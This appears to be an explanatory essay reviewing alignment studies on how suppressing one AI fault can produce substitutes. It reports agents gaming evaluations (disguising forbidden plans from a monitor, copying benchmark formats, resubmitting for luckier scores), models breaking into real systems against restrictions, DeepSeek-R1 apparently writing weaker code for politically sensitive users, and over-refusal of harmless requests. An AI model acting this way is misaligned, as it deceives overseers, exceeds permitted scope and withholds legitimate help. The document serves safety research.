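Agents create their own pressure to get around a rule, because they keep trying until a task succeeds. The nearest unblocked strategy argument predicts that they will look for something close to whatever the rule forbids. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) offers a small test of this prediction. The researchers had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 invent training methods that reduce faults in smaller models. The rules forbade the agents to train on benchmark data, and a monitor checked every proposal.

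The agents proposed 1,601 methods, and a later check found cheating in 39 of them. In ten cases, an agent built training data that copied a benchmark's format while trying to avoid the monitor's attention. In eight, possibly including some of the same cases, an agent disguised a forbidden plan in its proposal. The most common form, with 26 cases, was resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. So the predicted behaviour occurs, but it was rare here, and no method with a copied format or disguised plan reached the top three in its group. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents weren't trying hard to escape detection.

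Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises the models had been told were simulated. It then built a simulated exercise with no solution inside the permitted scope, where Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models about 30%. These results show that a model can put completing a task ahead of obeying a restriction, but they don't show that suppressing some other behaviour caused the problem. Anthropic found no single cause, and more alignment training reduced the biased reasoning that had accompanied the attacks.

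### Unlearning refusals in one subject

The spread from one behaviour to others is easier to study in a model that nobody rewards for the new behaviour. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) tried to stop two models with about 7 billion parameters from refusing requests in one subject, then measured refusals in seven subjects. A developer might want to suppress refusals in a medical chatbot, which has to answer questions that a general assistant should decline.

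They collected each model's own refusals and trained against them with NPO, one of the unlearning methods tested on the Challenger facts. It minimises the average of

(2/β) ln( 1 + (π(y)/p(y))^β )

where y is a refusal, p(y) is its probability under the original model, π(y) is its probability under the model in training, and β is a constant. The loss approaches 0 as the refusal becomes unlikely, so training has somewhere to stop, unlike gradient ascent. But the formula contains nothing about what the model should write instead. When Mushtaq and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights in Qwen, the model stopped giving its usual refusals to safety prompts and started refusing in the form of program code. They had to train the whole network to get answers.

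The table shows the percentage of prompts that each model refused. "Safety" is a mixed set of harmful requests from public tests.

| Model | Refusals unlearned | Safety | Cybersecurity | Bias | Toxicity | Medical and legal | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | None | 94.0 | 67.0 | 96.5 | 100 | 45.8 | 28.0 |
| Mistral | Cybersecurity | 64.0 | 6.0 | 94.5 | 99.0 | 39.6 | 28.0 |
| Mistral | Safety | 36.6 | 10.0 | 39.5 | 96.5 | 16.7 | 9.5 |
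| Qwen | None | 98.0 | 93.0 | 100 | 100 | 41.7 | 32.0 |
| Qwen | Cybersecurity | 91.0 | 10.0 | 94.5 | 100 | 41.7 | 32.0 |
| Qwen | Safety | 18.3 | 13.0 | 62.0 | 71.0 | 33.3 | 25.0 |

Unlearning cybersecurity refusals had few side effects in Qwen, but Mistral lost almost a third of its safety refusals. Unlearning safety refusals reduced refusals in nearly every area. Mistral kept 39% of its safety refusals, which were the target, but only 15% of its cybersecurity refusals, which were not. MMLU scores, which measure general knowledge, fell by only about one point in Mistral and 0.2 points in Qwen, so the usual check for collateral damage would have missed the problem.

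Mushtaq and colleagues call this emergent misalignment, but they measured only whether the models refused. A model that answers more requests hasn't necessarily acquired the kind of bad aims that the models trained on reckless advice seemed to have. Some of the subjects also overlap, since a request for help with a crime could belong under safety or cybersecurity. The fall in refusals of prompts about religious bias is better evidence that the effect spread, because those prompts have less in common with the target.

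A general tendency to refuse would explain the pattern. Suppose a model refuses when a shared refusal signal and a subject-specific signal add up to more than 1. If the shared signal is 0.7 and the safety signal is 0.6, training can stop safety refusals by lowering either one to 0.3. Both changes reduce the loss equally, but lowering the shared signal also stops refusals in every subject whose own signal is 0.7 or less. Unlearning safety refusals also cut Qwen's refusals of harmless prompts from 51.5% to 10.5%. This side effect is welcome, and it supports the explanation because a change confined to harmful requests wouldn't have produced it.

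Mushtaq and colleagues also compared the subjects' directions in an early layer. In Mistral, the safety direction overlapped with those of all the other subjects, and the cybersecurity direction overlapped mainly with safety, which matches where the damage appeared. With only two targets, this is weak evidence that overlap can predict where damage will spread, and Ong and colleagues found that overlap is a poor predictor of the side effects of steering.

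The spread also occurs without subtraction. For comparison, Mushtaq and colleagues trained the same models towards compliant answers written by less restricted models. This also lowered refusals on other topics, and Qwen's refusal rate on bias fell to 34.5%, a larger drop than with unlearning.

### Insecure code for politically sensitive users

DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, may show a more surprising kind of spread. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, reports that the model wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned subjects the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive. CrowdStrike ran the full model directly, so no external filter could have affected the results.

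CrowdStrike wrote 50 programming tasks and combined each with 121 irrelevant descriptions of who the code was for, such as a financial institution based in Taiwan. It ran every combination five times, and another language model judged how secure the code was. Without any description, 19% of the answers had vulnerabilities. When the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% did. This is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43%, though CrowdStrike describes it as almost 50%.

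That figure is weak evidence on its own. Each description gives 50 × 5 = 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 answers. If the baseline also comes from 250 answers, the difference is about 2.2 standard errors, and among 120 descriptions we would expect one or two increases that large by chance. The wider pattern is more convincing. CrowdStrike reports statistically significant effects for several descriptions, and the ones it names as making code less secure mention Tibet, the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. Random variation wouldn't be concentrated in politically sensitive descriptions. The judge agreed with a human reviewer on 91% of a sample of 85 answers, and its mistakes would matter most if the description itself influenced its verdicts.

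In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked for a complete website for a Uyghur community group. The result looked finished, with a sign-up form and an administrator's page, but the program never checked who was logged in, so anyone could open that page. Every repetition of the request produced a site with severe flaws. Requests for a football fan club's website produced much milder flaws.

DeepSeek-R1 refused outright to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always wrote it. In some of these cases, its reasoning included a note that the group was sensitive, a decision to focus on the technical request and a detailed plan, but its answer was a one-line refusal. This fits the finding by Qi and colleagues that safety training mostly changes how an answer begins.

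CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to follow "core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggests that training the model to comply may have taught it to associate the names of certain groups with something bad, which then affected its work for them. CrowdStrike presents this as a possibility, since nobody outside DeepSeek knows how the model was trained.

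The weak code could instead be a milder form of the refusal, in which the model partly complies with a request it has learned to decline. That would be a direct result of the training rather than a spread to other behaviour. The association could also come from the original training text, with no suppression involved. CrowdStrike also tested a smaller model, a version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained further on R1's answers, and found much the same pattern, often stronger. Llama didn't start from DeepSeek's original training text, so the bias probably passed through R1's answers, but this doesn't show how R1 acquired it. Comparing R1 just before and just after its political training would be much more informative.

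### Ten faults reduced

The best evidence that suppressing one unwanted behaviour doesn't always produce others comes from the automated researchers. Chen and colleagues gave them ten faults to reduce, including sycophancy, deception, reward hacking, hallucination and compliance with disguised harmful requests. The models had 2 to 7 billion parameters, and each training run took about 30 minutes on one processor.

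Every fault had three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares across benchmarks, which is 0 if any share is 0. Closing 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would give an ordinary average of 40% but a geometric mean of 0, so a method gained nothing by moving a fault from one kind of test to another.

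For all ten faults, the top-ranked method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and nearly always reduced the fault in conversations where another model improvised ways to provoke it. The faults became less common but didn't disappear. For sycophancy, the best method closed only 26.4% of the gap.

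Chen and colleagues tested for side effects using small samples of three standard tests. They rejected a method only if the 95% confidence interval for its score lay entirely below the original model's, so a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points could pass. General knowledge scores held steady or improved in eight of the ten cases. School mathematics scores did so in seven, but fell by 10 points after the training against reward hacking. Scores for following precise instructions fell in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. No single fall was statistically significant, but if each score had been equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of all ten falling would have been about one in a thousand. The true chance is higher because the cases share the same prompts and some share a starting model, but the methods probably did make the models worse at following instructions.

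These runs also couldn't detect a new fault of another kind, because each one measured only the fault it was trying to reduce. Chen and colleagues therefore ran two larger experiments, on GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B, in which twelve agents worked for a week to reduce ten faults at once. These faults differed somewhat from the earlier ones and included self-harm, harassment and emotional reliance. A judge rated 548 provocative conversations for each trained version. A version failed if it did significantly worse on any of the ten faults, produced gibberish, refused more harmless requests or showed more signs of recognising the test. Qwen also had to pass a mathematics test.

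| | GLM-4-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained versions scored | 340 | 227 |
| Improved on all ten problems | 116 | 141 |
| Average severity, original model (1–10) | 6.20 | 6.54 |
| Average severity, best version that passed | 4.92 | 4.30 |
| Versions rejected | 73 | 90 |
| Rejected at least partly for over-refusal | 69 | 84 |

Reducing one of the ten problems rarely made another significantly worse. Two versions of GLM and none of Qwen were rejected under the rule against significantly worsening any problem. Smaller setbacks were common, however, and 135 versions of GLM became somewhat more helpful with harmful tasks.

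Over-refusal was the substitute that did appear. The highest-scoring version of GLM scored 48.0 on a combined measure of improvement, compared with 21.6 for the best version that passed, but it refused many more harmless requests. The two winning versions may also have become more prone to over-refusal. Their over-refusal ratings were slightly higher than those of the original models, but they passed because the differences were within the margin of error.

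In a final experiment, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 prepared about 2,400 training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. The agent made more than 50 attempts over about 60 hours, with similar checks for side effects. The best version scored 65% on the ten original faults, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

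The check for test awareness looked only at what the models wrote. Both original models scored almost exactly 1 out of 10, where 1 means no sign of awareness. A model that recognised a test without mentioning it would also score 1, and Anthropic's own testing before release gave no warning of misbehaviour as serious as the break-ins. Nobody measured whether the fixes changed how openly the models reasoned, or how well they wrote, programmed or acted as agents over several days. The same limits apply to the automated researchers, whose results are easiest to check when a fault has a good public benchmark. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that when people can't easily check the results, such research may contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, which would make developers wrongly confident.

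### What the cleaner cases have in common

Comparing the studies is risky because they used different models and measures, but two of them include comparisons in which only one thing changed at a time.

Chen and colleagues tested whether several benchmarks were needed. One team worked on a single test of prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing. The team closed 70.9% of the gap on that test, but on two other tests of the same fault, it closed one gap by only 2.0% and widened the other by 11.9%. Three more teams each worked on one test of harmful compliance. All improved on their own test, but on the tests they hadn't seen, their best methods made almost no difference on average. Methods that failed the check for over-refusal, which is refusing harmless requests, scored far better than those that passed, and one left a model that answered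 only 6% of harmless requests. Working on a single test therefore produced narrow fixes, and without the extra check, the methods that scored best would also have been ones that caused over-refusal.

Training on examples of behaviour to keep also helped. When Mushtaq and colleagues added refusals from the other subjects and some harmless conversations to the training data, Mistral's refusal rate on cybersecurity recovered from 10% to 69.5%, slightly above its original level. Its refusal rate on bias recovered only from 39.5% to 56.5%. With the same additions, training towards compliant answers restored Mistral's refusal rate on bias almost completely, to 96%, and raised its rate on cybersecurity to 99%. Qwen's refusals recovered only partially with both methods. Nearly two thirds of the automated researchers' methods had a similar safeguard, which kept the model close to its original behaviour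 or mixed in ordinary training data.

The automated researchers also seldom relied on suppression alone. Most trained their models on good answers or on comparisons between good and bad ones, and only 19% of the methods included a term that directly made unwanted words less likely. For sycophancy, the best method first steered a copy of the model away from the sycophantic direction, then trained the original to imitate the copy's answers. Agents that could only train on example answers closed at most 6.0% of the gap. Agents that could also hold the model close to its unsteered original, or imitate that original's answers to neutral questions, closed up to 18.7%, compared with 26.4% when any method was allowed. Each figure comes from one search on one small model.

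None of these comparisons tests what happens if the old behaviour is still rewarded. In the rigged-tests example, a developer who penalises the model's written plans leaves the reward for rigging in place. By contrast, nothing rewarded the fault in the automated researchers' experiments once the short training run was over. Chen and colleagues did not check whether their improvements survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks. A harder test would be to train one of the repaired models on work where flattery or cheating gets more reward, then measure both the original fault and its likely substitutes.
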